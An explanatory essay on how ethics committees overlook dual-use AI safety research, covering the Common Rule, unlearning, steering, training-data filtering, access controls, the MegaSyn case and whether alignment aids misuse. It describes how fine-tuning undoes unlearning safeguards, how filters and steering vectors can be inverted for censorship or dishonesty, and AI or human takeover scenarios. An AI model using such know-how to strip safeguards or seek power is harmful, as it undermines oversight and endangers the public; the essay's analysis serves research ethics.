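# Ethics review of dual-use AI safety research that uses public data and no human subjects

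## What is this research, and why do ethics committees seldom review it?

Much research on the safety of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, uses public data and no human participants. To make models safer, researchers download one, test which questions it can answer and which requests it refuses, change it, and test it again. University ethics committees exist to protect people who take part in research, so a project with no participants usually does not come before one.

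This gap matters because the research often has dual use, meaning that its methods, results or datasets can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A developer can use a list of questions about dangerous pathogens to check a model before release, but somebody else can use the same list to work out what to learn, and might then harm people who were never in the study.

Dual use is especially awkward for this field because much of it is about techniques meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, and to build or test these techniques, someone has to work out what the harmful knowledge is. In unlearning, for example, researchers retrain a finished model until it loses some body of knowledge. In data filtering, they leave hazardous texts out before training starts. Restricted access lets only approved people use a model, or some of its abilities.

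### An invented project

The following project is invented but ordinary for the field. A university team is worried that an open-weight model is too good at answering questions about growing and handling dangerous viruses. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behaviour. The team wants to remove the model's knowledge of how to grow and handle these viruses while leaving the rest of its knowledge of biology intact.

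The team gathers published papers on the hazardous topics and a separate set on ordinary biology. It then adjusts the model's parameters in small steps so that the model gets worse at predicting the hazardous texts but stays good at predicting the ordinary ones. The team tests the model before and after these changes on a public benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If each question has four options, random guessing scores about 25 percent. The team hopes for a score of about 25 percent on the hazardous questions and no change on the general ones.

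By the end, the team has a paper, code, the list of hazardous papers, the edited model and a table of scores for each question. Anything it releases along with the paper is an artefact. An artefact's marginal uplift is the help it gives a harmful actor beyond what was already available. As a number, it would be the actor's chance of success with the release minus the chance without it. In this case, the original model is already on the internet and the papers are already in libraries, so releasing another copy of any one of them adds almost nothing. The marginal uplift from a sorted list of the papers that matter is harder to judge.

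### The committee and its remit

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) approves research on human subjects; elsewhere, a research ethics committee usually does. IRBs work under a federal policy nicknamed the "Common Rule" because many agencies share it. The relevant text is *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Energy Department has its own copy in Title 10.

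An IRB has at least five members, including at least one from a scientific field, at least one from a nonscientific field and at least one with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a project, require changes or reject it. It can invite outside specialists, but they can't vote. The membership rules don't require anyone who knows machine learning or biological weapons, which is unsurprising, since the expertise they do require is for "safeguarding the rights and welfare of human subjects". IRBs also developed around medicine. When the American Association of University Professors examined the system, clinical and biomedical work made up about 75 percent of what IRBs reviewed.

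The Common Rule covers research involving human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that pays for its own safety research can therefore fall outside the rule even if the research involves human subjects. Universities, however, often apply the IRB requirement to research without federal funding, according to the AAUP, so the invented team should assume that the human-subjects test applies to it.

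### Running the project through the test

The University of Washington's *WORKSHEET Human Subjects Research Determination* (2025) turns the federal definitions into a checklist for researchers. If a project isn't research, or doesn't involve human subjects, the researcher can stop there, and no IRB review is necessary.

**Is it research?** The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including development, testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It excludes journalism and scholarship about particular individuals, public health surveillance, criminal investigation and authorised national security operations. The invented project is research because the team has a plan and wants to publish a method that other people can use on other models.

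A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator either obtains and uses information through intervention or interaction, or handles identifiable private information. The National Academies trace this two-part definition to the regulations of January 1981, which the 1991 policy repeated. The 1981 text covered investigators who obtain identifiable private information, and the current text also covers those who use, study, analyse or generate it.

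Much depends on what "about" means. The University of Washington worksheet gives the example of a researcher who asks hospital staff how their hospital responds to breaches of confidentiality. The information is not about the staff if the researcher wants to learn the hospital's procedures, but the same question yields information about the staff if the researcher wants to know how many of them can answer it correctly.

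The invented project has no human subjects, so the test could stop there. The team interacts with nobody. Most virology authors are alive, but what their papers report about a virus is not information about them. The benchmark questions are also about viruses.

A small change to the study can make it human subjects research without changing the hazard in the published model. If the team emails ten virologists to check whether the benchmark's answers are correct, then by the worksheet's reasoning this is like asking about hospital procedures, and the virologists are not subjects. But if the team asks the same ten people to take the benchmark, so that the paper can compare the model with experts, they become human subjects, because their scores are information about them that the team got by interacting with them.

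**Is the information private and identifiable?** The team doesn't have to answer this question, but it would if one of its papers were, say, a case report on a laboratory worker who caught an infection, because that is information about a person. Under the rule, such information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where the person can reasonably expect no observation or recording, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows, or can readily find out, who the person is.

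A published case report fails the first of these tests, because the University of Washington treats publicly available data as not private. The university warns of grey areas, and describes some behaviour on social media as "semi-private". It also advises that information is almost always private if obtaining it requires permission. Safety researchers could easily misread that advice, because people who hold hazardous datasets sometimes require an application for access, to guard against misuse. A set of virology questions with restricted access is still not about anyone, so it involves no human subject.

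**Does an exemption apply?** Exemptions are for research that has human subjects, so "exempt" and "not human subjects research" are different findings, though people often confuse them. The relevant exemption covers secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose. Section 46.104(d)(4)(i) exempts such research when the identifiable private information is publicly available. Since public information is mostly not private, this exemption probably matters mainly in borderline cases. A neighbouring clause exempts research in which the investigator records the information so that subjects' identities cannot readily be traced, and neither contacts nor re-identifies the subjects.

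Unlike some other exemptions, these two do not require a limited IRB review. A safety team could therefore collect public forum posts to study how people try to get dangerous help from chatbots, and face no IRB review under the federal rule even though its data includes real people.

Researchers at the University of Washington may apply the test themselves, unless they want to claim the public health surveillance exclusion. The university advises them to save the completed worksheet for their records and for dealings with journal editors and conference organisers. The invented team's only contact with the ethics system may therefore be a form that it fills in and keeps, in which case the IRB would not know that the project exists. Some universities want their own staff to decide, but the staff would apply the same definitions.

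### Wider readings of "human subject"

The definitions can change. Federal agencies that use the Common Rule must re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" at least every four years, and must also consider which analytic technologies can generate it. The concern is re-identification, in which someone works out who is in a dataset stripped of names by matching it against other data, and AI makes that matching easier.

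One university has already acted on that worry. In University of Washington's *For the Record* (2025), a newsletter for researchers, the office that runs the university's IRBs announced that its reading of "human subject" was missing some research that an IRB ought to see. From 2 September 2025, some AI research on de-identified data, which previously needed no review, would need it. The conditions are narrow, and all of them must hold:

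- a principal investigator in the School of Medicine leads the research;
- the research involves AI and the secondary use of de-identified data from UW Medicine, the university's health system;
- the data, if someone re-identified them, would fall into the university's upper risk levels, which take in health information, financial account details, personnel records and information about illegal behaviour.

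Even then, the policy does not apply if the data stay inside a secure UW Medicine environment, or if a certified "honest broker" (an intermediary between researchers and the records) has found the risk of re-identification to be low. The policy seems stable, since the worksheet's change log records only one later revision, in February 2026, which the University of Washington describes as a formatting change.

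The university extended review by reinterpreting a definition, without any change in federal law. The extension would not cover the hypothetical project, which uses no hospital data and has no one in its data who could be re-identified. But it might well cover a medical-school group that moved de-identified patient notes outside the secure environment to train the same open-weight model on them.

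The University of Washington's guidance for studies affected by the new review lists the main risks for researchers and the IRB to consider: accuracy and reliability, bias and equity, privacy and security, and transparency and explainability. It sorts projects by stage, from discovery through translation to deployment, and reserves the closest scrutiny for systems that could affect patients' treatment. These concerns are sensible for a hospital, but the list omits deliberate misuse of the finished model by an outsider.

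Other countries have somewhat different rules for public data, but the outcome is similar. Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement, issued by the three federal research funding agencies, does not require ethics review for research that relies only on public information if the information is available through a legal mechanism and protected by law, or if it is in the public domain and the people it concerns have no reasonable expectation of privacy. The United Kingdom has no general statute like the Common Rule. Universities and funders there set their own policies, and some universities ask for at least a short application for work on existing data.

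The European Union differs more sharply in its data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data even when they are public, and the UK kept a close copy of it after leaving the EU. Even the author names on the invented team's papers are personal data. A European team can therefore have legal duties over material that an American IRB would pass with little scrutiny. Those duties protect the people in the data, so they don't cover data that describe only a virus.

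### The long-range-effects clause

If the hypothetical team did ask ten virologists to take the benchmark, an IRB would have to review the project, but would the board consider misuse?

Before an IRB approves a study, it must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge likely to result. Under the same provision, section 46.111(a)(2), the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. The only example given is the effect of research on public policy. This wording was still in the Code of Federal Regulations as of 4 June 2026.

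The board would review the virologists' consent forms, ask how the team will store the scores, and perhaps ask whether a bad score could embarrass anyone. It should not consider whether to put the team's list of hazardous papers online, because that is a question about applying the knowledge gained. The board therefore counts the value of the knowledge in a study's favour without weighing the harm that other people might do with that knowledge.

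Research ethicists have written about this clause. *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, from PRIMR, a US association for people who work in research ethics, discusses it alongside a notorious 2017 study whose researchers claimed that an algorithm could recognise sexual orientation from a face. They had trained it on social media images of people who were open about their orientation. Critics feared that repressive governments might misuse such a tool, a kind of harm that falls outside the board's remit. In medicine, Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* raises the possibility that AI systems might use clinical data to recommend biased treatment or insurance decisions. It concedes that some would object, citing the same clause, that such applications are outside an IRB's remit.

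There are arguments for the clause. Elisa Hurley, who was executive director of PRIMR when she wrote about it, attributes the traditional tolerance of bad downstream uses to academic freedom and an assumption that peer review will weed out poor science. A reader who replied to her argues against the clause but gives what may be the better defence of it, recalling a meeting at which it became clear that some IRB staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. If a board could block studies over their eventual social effects, it could block studies whose conclusions its members dislike.

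An IRB could try to consider misuse when it weighs the "importance of the knowledge" a study may produce. If the study will foreseeably get people hurt, the board would treat that importance as negative and subtract it from the benefits. But this uses a general phrase to override the specific sentence that follows it in the same paragraph, which tells boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge. A narrower argument looks more promising, because the rule does not define "long-range", and somebody downloading a hazardous file the day after publication is hardly a long-range effect in the way that a shift in public policy is. Even if a board accepted that, the criterion would still cover only risks *to subjects*. The Common Rule mentions risks to "subjects or others" in one place, where it requires IRBs to have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems, but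 that duty arises only in research the rule already covers.

None of this comes up for the invented project as first described, because the project leaves the system two steps earlier. When a paper describes its research as "not human subjects research," that finding is about participants and doesn't indicate whether the work could be misused. If the team reversed its method and used the same public papers and benchmark to make the model better at handling dangerous viruses, the project would still be research that involved no interaction with people and no private information, and the team could tick the same boxes on the same worksheet.

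By 2022, officials were aware that ethics review leaves some people out. A letter published that year by HHS, the US health department, includes the question of whether other ethical considerations in AI research are relevant "for those who are not human subjects" (HHS, 2022). The department's advisory committee on research protections (SACHRP) approved its advice, *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), that October. As the title suggests, the advice is for boards that review research on human subjects.

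The clause binds only IRBs, so others may still consider misuse. An institution's officials may stop a study that its IRB has approved, and the head of a federal agency may extend some or all of the policy to research it would not otherwise cover. Hurley wonders whether to strike the clause or leave questions of misuse to separate bodies, and a few committees already consider misuse.

The Common Rule may change soon, though perhaps not its long-range-effects clause. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, reports that HHS is preparing a proposal to revise the rule. Her newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, so its account of the motives should be read with some caution, but it quotes the department's notice directly. The quoted aims are to reduce administrative burden and to "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities".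 Gill is concerned about consent and undue influence, and neither she nor the passages she quotes mention the long-range-effects clause. HHS had not published the proposed text as of her article of 20 September 2026.

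## How can a tool that reduces misuse also serve misuse?

Suppose the invented team succeeds, and its open-weight model can no longer answer questions about growing dangerous viruses. The team's work could still help someone do harm, by any of three routes:

- Someone undoes the mechanism. They take the edited model and bring back the knowledge that the team removed.
- Someone applies the mechanism to another target. They keep the team's code, replace the virology papers with other texts, and remove a different body of knowledge.
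- Someone exploits an artefact that the team built along the way. They may have no interest in the model at all, and simply read the list of hazardous papers.

These differ a lot in how much they add to what an attacker can already do. An attacker who undoes the team's edit gets back roughly the original model, which was already available online. Undoing the edit matters much more when no unedited copy is available, for instance when a company releases a powerful new model only because it trusts the safeguard. Applying the code to another target gets easier as the technique improves. The list of papers is just as useful to an attacker if the technique fails, so even a project with a negative result can produce something dangerous.

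### Unlearning

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define unlearning by the same two aims that the invented team had, removing some knowledge and preserving the rest. Many methods combine these aims in a single quantity, which training then makes as small as possible:

L = F + λR

The retain term, R, measures how badly the model predicts the texts in the retain set, which for the invented team are the ordinary biology texts. Keeping R small keeps the model good at ordinary biology. The usual measure, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

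The forget term, F, covers the forget set, here the virology papers. In the simplest version, F is the same measure with a minus sign in front, so the total shrinks as the model gets worse at predicting those papers. Other versions train the model to give a substitute answer, such as "I don't know". The minus-sign version has no floor, because a prediction can always get worse, and a model trained on F alone may end up writing gibberish about everything. The retain term guards against that. If its weight, λ, is too high, the model keeps the hazardous knowledge, and if it is too low, the model loses ordinary biology as well.

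Neither term refers to danger, so the procedure is protective only because of what is in the forget set. A government that denies that its soldiers once fired on a crowd could fill the forget set with newspaper reports, memoirs and court records of the shooting, fill the retain set with the rest of the country's history, and run the team's code unchanged. It could also use the team's test of success. Scores on questions about the shooting should fall to about 25 percent while scores on general history hold steady.

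Researchers already use these methods on different targets for legitimate purposes. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists a 2023 project that used one combination of techniques to suppress harmful answers, remove the text of the Harry Potter books and reduce hallucination (made-up output). Other projects in the survey removed private information or gender bias.

*Machine Unlearning* (2023) warns that autocrats and criminals could use unlearning for censorship, making perfectly acceptable information unavailable. It also warns that if unlearning becomes quick and cheap, even developers with no malicious intent may decide to train on whatever they like without asking permission and fix any problems later.

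Published unlearning code would probably add less to what a censor can already do than the example suggests. A government that controls a chatbot can make it refuse questions about the shooting or screen its answers, and *Machine Unlearning* predicts that this sort of blocking will be unlearning's biggest competitor. Unlearning would give the censor more mainly when the model's weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the screen.

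But when weights are public, unlearning can be undone fairly easily, which is a problem for the censor as well as the safety team. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently defeat existing tamper-resistant techniques. That is very little work compared with training the original model. Liu and colleagues also cite studies that recovered supposedly forgotten information with the right prompts alone.

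It is also hard to decide what a model should unlearn, because hazardous and ordinary biology overlap. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) questions the assumption that developers can identify a dual-use topic such as synthetic biology and remove it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a model that loses one way of making a harmful substance and derives another from its remaining information. It describes privacy as the most viable use of unlearning, because the developer can remove specific records without having to define an ability.

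These weaknesses are a bigger problem for the safety team than for the censor. A censor who offers a chatbot over the web only needs to keep ordinary users from coming across the shooting. The safety team has released its weights, so its edit must hold up against anyone who downloads the model and has a decent computer.

### Steering

Steering leaves the parameters alone and changes what happens inside the model while it runs. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Researchers look for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a concept. For honesty, they might average the activations over honest statements and subtract the average over dishonest ones. They then add a multiple of the result at one or more layers:

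h' = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the concept vector, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. If v has length 1, the component of the activations along v changes by α, since v·h' = v·h + α. The same code and saved vector push the model towards honesty when α is positive and towards dishonesty when it is negative.

Whether steering serves misuse depends on the choice of concept as well as the sign. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses representation engineering, a family of techniques that includes steering. By inserting the right representations, researchers have made models more or less honest, helpful, fair or inclined to seek power. The good direction is fairly obvious for honesty but not for helpfulness, because a more helpful model is also more helpful to someone asking how to grow a dangerous virus.

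Setting α to zero restores the original model, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can do this simply by leaving out the steering step. Steering therefore works as a safeguard only while the developer runs the model. Misuse also depends on who runs the model, because steering requires access to the activations, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out. With a closed model, only the designers have that access, unless someone steals the weights.

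A released concept vector probably gives a misuser little help. It is a list of a few thousand numbers that usually works only on the model it came from, and it contains no readable facts about viruses. It saves a misuser the modest effort of computing one themselves.

### Filtering the training data

A filter that keeps hazardous text out of a model's training data can also be used to collect that text. Filtering seems safer than unlearning because the model never learns the material, but the developer has to find the hazardous text in order to exclude it. A classifier scores each document, and the developer trains only on documents that score below a threshold. If someone changes the program to keep documents at or above the threshold instead, it returns the documents the developer excluded.

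The fullest public test of filtering training data for biological hazards is by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They filtered in up to two stages. The first stage searched the training documents for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any document with at least two of those terms went on to a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The term search cleared about 92 percent of documents in the main training phase, so the classifier had to process only the rest, and running it took an estimated 0.83 percent of the computation used to train the model.

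The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The final phase of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more instructional and specialist text. The strong filter discarded every document that the word search flagged, which was 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase and 9.36 percent in the final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, and so discarded only 4.96 percent.

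The filtered models scored at chance on one kind of test of hazardous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. On multiple-choice questions, filtering did somewhat worse than circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material. When the researchers attacked the models by training them further on hazardous biology, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. A concurrent proof of concept by Lee and colleagues also used models trained on filtered data, but it tested only 500 steps, on models of up to 500 million parameters.

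People can also undo a safeguard by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on harmless encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more hazardous knowledge than before. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could disable circuit breaking without noticing.

These results need some caution because the tests measure knowledge that borders on bioweapons, not the ability to make one. They use WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on it, so the researchers had to prepare harder subsets. The models were also small and deliberately undertrained by current standards. A more capable model might reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from the biology that remains, and this experiment can't rule that out.

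Filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied to them. When the researchers gave a filtered model a relevant abstract, it could answer questions about the hazardous topic quite well. Circuit breaking helped, but no defence they tried withstood further training combined with supplied text. This gap may matter less than it seems because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, if a search tool can find the dangerous document for the model, a person could have used the tool directly.

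The filter is designed to remove too much rather than too little, which suits a developer but makes it less useful to someone who wants to collect hazardous text. The strong filter would flag about 84,000 of every million documents in the main phase, and many of those must be ordinary science and medicine. The classifier is more selective, so it would help a collector more, especially with a stricter threshold.

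An attacker would gain more from the original set of 24,453 documents, which its owners share only with researchers who register. The set is dual-use, because O'Brien and colleagues used it both to build the word list for their defence and as training material for their simulated attack.

A developer can also use filtering on a different target. The imaginary government could filter reports of the shooting out of the training data, and people who downloaded the model would then struggle to restore the event through further training. They could still paste in a newspaper article, but only if they knew there was something to look for. The more tamper-resistant filtering becomes, the better it protects whatever gap the developer chose to create. Only organisations that can afford to train a model from scratch can do this, but they include governments.

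This misuse would also be difficult to detect. By the time *Deep Ignorance* was published, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a filter for pathogens also removed something else.

O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false biology, then trained their own models on the result, hoping to make those models confidently wrong. If this worked, a propagandist could do the same with false history. The method worked poorly and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that their false documents were too disconnected to implant a coherent belief, so a more careful attempt might work better.

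### Access controls

Unlearning and filtering take knowledge away from everyone, including people who need it to make vaccines. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes deciding whether to answer based on who is asking. A vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, and so might someone who has split a harmful question into innocent-looking parts. The wording is identical, so a system that relies only on the wording has to answer both people or refuse both.

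Under Wybitul's proposal, a classifier sorts each answer into a risk category before the user sees it, and the system checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. Most answers would need no credentials. Answers on advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or advanced cybersecurity would require an institutional email address and confirmation from an authorised representative of the institution. The system would refuse clearly harmful requests whoever made them.

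All three routes are open here too. Someone can undo the control by borrowing or stealing a credential, or by already working at an approved laboratory. An operator can change its target by replacing "advanced virology" with "labour unrest" and "research institution" with "state broadcaster", without changing the rest of the system. The artefact that can be exploited is the log. Wybitul suggests recording verified users' activity for audit, which would help an investigator after an attack but would also produce a list of people who ask about dangerous biology and where they work.

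Access control can do damage even when nobody abuses it. For example, an independent auditor checking whether a model gives dangerous virology advice needs the answers that the system withholds, but may be a freelancer, a journalist or a small charity with no recognised institution to vouch for them. A developer that controls the list of approved users can also exclude people whose findings it expects to dislike. The public would then have to take the developer's word that the model is safe.

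Wybitul concedes that the scheme would reduce users' privacy somewhat, give people unequal access and sometimes block harmless requests. It would help auditors a little because the requirements would be public, which makes arbitrary exclusions easier to spot, and third parties would do the checking. But if the developer writes the requirements, having an outside company check email addresses doesn't make the system independent.

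Restricting access also concentrates power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a tradeoff in releasing model weights. Public weights let more people misuse a model, but they also help independent and poorly funded safety researchers, and limiting powerful AI to a small group makes it easier for that group to dominate everyone else. An access system can stop a stranger from getting help creating a virus, but it does little to prevent misuse by the people who run it.

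Developers can combine access control with filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the hazardous knowledge, then connecting it to a restricted database only when a trusted user is asking. This makes use of a gap in filtering, which is that the model can still use documents it has never learned from. The approach suits a model that stays on the developer's own servers, because anyone can connect a model with public weights to any source they choose.

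### MegaSyn

The censorship examples above are hypothetical, but in drug discovery, a company reversed a protective component to demonstrate how it could serve misuse, and wrote about it.

In 2020, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals of Raleigh, North Carolina, to speak about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and three co-authors (Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi) described what followed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They wrote in the article's opening, reproduced in Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

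The company had a program called MegaSyn that invented molecules and scored them. It added points when another model predicted that a molecule would act on the intended target in the body and subtracted points for predicted toxicity. The toxicity penalty was meant to protect future patients, but for the conference, the researchers turned it into a reward. They trained the system on molecules from a public database, and the underlying software resembled open-source tools.

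In less than six hours, MegaSyn produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. These included a nerve agent, several other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than known agents. Urbina told Scientific American that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

The project used public data and enrolled no participants, so under the human-subjects test it would have had no more reason to go before an IRB than the invented team's project. In a passage quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the researchers say that people in their own field, drug discovery, aren't trained to consider misuse, and that machine learning research doesn't even require it.

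The demonstration showed how easily someone can redirect a molecule generator, but it did not show that the particular molecules were toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, makes this distinction, which news coverage tended to blur. There is also a statistical reason to doubt the predicted toxicity, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring molecules will also pick up some for which the toxicity predictor is wrong.

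Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes repeatedly found that things possible in theory were impossible in practice. She thought regulation might be premature without better evidence. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins replied, in effect, that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons programme. The two positions are compatible, because a faster first step helps only if the later steps are feasible, and the experiment didn't examine those. "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" does warn about one later step, synthesis, because companies offer to make chemicals to order with few if any checks.

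The researchers decided to stop before narrowing down the list or testing anything on it, and wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line by running the program at all. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop once they had shown that the threat was plausible. The researchers withheld details of the method from the article, and Ekins recalls that the editor and reviewers then cut more.

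The article led to invitations from the White House and from a workshop linked to the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban, and to a phone call from the FBI, so it may have done some of the good its authors hoped for. But in later slides, Ekins asks of the publication, "should it have even happened?" and recommends weighing benefits against risks before such work starts. The 40,000 molecules are already on a team's server by the time it is deciding what to leave out of its paper.

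### Is alignment itself dual use?

MegaSyn did what its operators asked both times. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a general problem with AI systems that do what they are asked. Alignment research tries to make systems do what their designers or users want, and a system that does this reliably will also do it for people who want something terrible.

The main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a hypothetical AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than humans. A misaligned AGI may try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. But a would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AGI that keeps pursuing goals of its own. Alignment removes that obstacle, so while it lowers the risk that AI takes over, it raises the risk that some people use AI to take over. A milder version of this problem might affect current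 systems.

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that this follows from the definition, since a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, arguing that alignment is always with some group, and that if the group includes everyone whose interests count morally, nobody is left outside it for the system to mistreat. This is a good answer to the argument from definition, but it is less reassuring in practice, because someone can use the same training methods to align the same model with a much smaller group. The choice of group has the same role here as the choice of forget set in unlearning.

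The way developers train current models gives some support to this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In constitutional AI, another language model supplies the comparisons. Bai and colleagues, who introduced constitutional AI in 2022, acknowledged that it makes "pernicious systems" easier to train, as well as good ones. Developers usually use these methods to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Training for harmlessness is supposed to stop people from using the other two qualities for bad ends, but a small amount of further training can remove the harmlessness, leaving a model that is helpful and honest to everyone, including people who want to misuse it.

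One response is to aim for partial alignment, enough to prevent an AI takeover but too little for anyone to use the system to establish a dictatorship. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung allow that this might work, but they point out that partial alignment could still permit misuse, since a very powerful system might need to obey a malicious user only once.

Another response is to build an AI that refuses to be misused. If an AGI were far more capable than the people trying to exploit it and had the goal of resisting them, it would probably succeed. But training may miss some kinds of misuse, and customers tend not to want an assistant that resists instructions. Many safety researchers also have a reason to avoid this approach, because they want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals later. Someone who can correct a system's goals can also replace them with worse ones.

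Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness research, which tries to make a model's behaviour stable under attack without changing the behaviour itself. They see no comparably direct path from this work to a misuse catastrophe. They are probably right about catastrophes, but the filtering example suggests that robustness research can still serve less severe misuse, because it protects whatever behaviour the developer has installed, including censorship.

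This argument is more convincing about the field as a whole than about a single alignment paper, though its authors call the matter "necessarily speculative" and examine only a few techniques. A large effort to make very powerful systems controllable should include some thought about who will control them. But the marginal uplift from one paper may be small, because companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models obedient whether or not academics help. MegaSyn also shows that some misuse needs no alignment research, since a narrow program will maximise whatever score its user writes.

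For this reason, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more weight on governance than on narrow technical fixes. They expect that slowing the race between developers, or requiring outside risk assessments before deployment, would reduce one of the two risks without increasing the other. But this depends on reasonably benign governments, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves list malevolent governments among those who might force designers to misuse an AGI.

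## Who can be harmed when nobody takes part in the study?

Research can harm people while it is still under way, as well as through misuse after release. Somebody's old forum posts may end up in a dataset about criminals, or an automated test may reach a stranger's computer. These people have not agreed to take part, and an IRB may never ask about them.

### People in public data

Some safety projects collect material that is more personal than the invented team's virology papers. Suppose a team copies thousands of posts from a forum where users trade tricks for getting chatbots to help with weapons. The project would probably not need IRB review because the posts are public.

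The code of ethics at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, makes no exception for public data. The conference's handbook for authors applies the same data rules to public and private datasets (NeurIPS, 2026).

A dataset should expose as little identifying information as possible unless the people concerned have given informed consent. If the team publishes posts word for word, anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find who wrote it, even if the team has deleted the usernames. The dataset would then mark that person as someone who wanted help with a weapon, when they may have been a bored teenager or another safety researcher. The team could avoid most of this risk by publishing paraphrases or totals instead.

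Anyone who creates a dataset from real people's data should ask those people for explicit consent or explain why they couldn't. A team studying 10,000 pseudonymous posters, many of whom left the forum years ago, can credibly say it was unable to ask them all, but a team studying 40 posters who all accept private messages can't, even if the most interesting ones might refuse. Posting in public doesn't amount to agreeing to be in a study. Someone who writes for a few hundred regulars may reasonably expect the post to be forgotten within a week.

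Creators sometimes withdraw a dataset because it is obsolete or they have found a problem with it, but copies usually remain elsewhere. NeurIPS tells authors to check with the creators that a dataset is still available for use, and to stop using one that has been withdrawn, except for audit or critical assessment. Safety researchers may need that exception, for example to measure how much personal information a model repeats from a withdrawn dataset. They would have a hard time justifying the use of that dataset to train a new filter just because it was convenient.

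Authors must also respect dataset licences. A licence sets out what the owner of a dataset permits, and the owner is often not the person the data describes. If someone collects forum posts and releases them under a licence that allows any use, a safety team that uses them has the collector's permission but not the posters'. Licensing affects the invented team differently, because it can publish the titles of its virology papers but may have no right to republish the full texts, even if it read them legally through a university library.

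People who are missing from a dataset can also be harmed. If the team uses its English-language forum posts to build a detector for suspicious requests, the detector may misjudge people who write in other dialects or languages. NeurIPS asks authors to assess how well a dataset represents its intended population and to report the assessment in the paper.

### People who rate, label and attack

A paper can report a model's score with little information about the people who produced it. Annotators label documents as hazardous or harmless and judge whether a model's answer was dangerous. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, and have to read the output when they succeed. Some are contractors, but many are colleagues doing a favour.

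In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) relied on favours from labmates. They tested how well ten language models could plan chemistry experiments. The study used simulated reactions and was not safety research, but safety researchers often use a similar design. Two of the models also graded the others' reasoning. To check those grades, two labmates with chemistry expertise volunteered to grade a sample of 60 pieces of reasoning without pay.

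Kuroki and colleagues answered "not applicable" to the questions about human subjects and IRB approval on NeurIPS's checklist for authors. They explained that they had not obtained formal review and considered it unnecessary for a voluntary assessment of model outputs.

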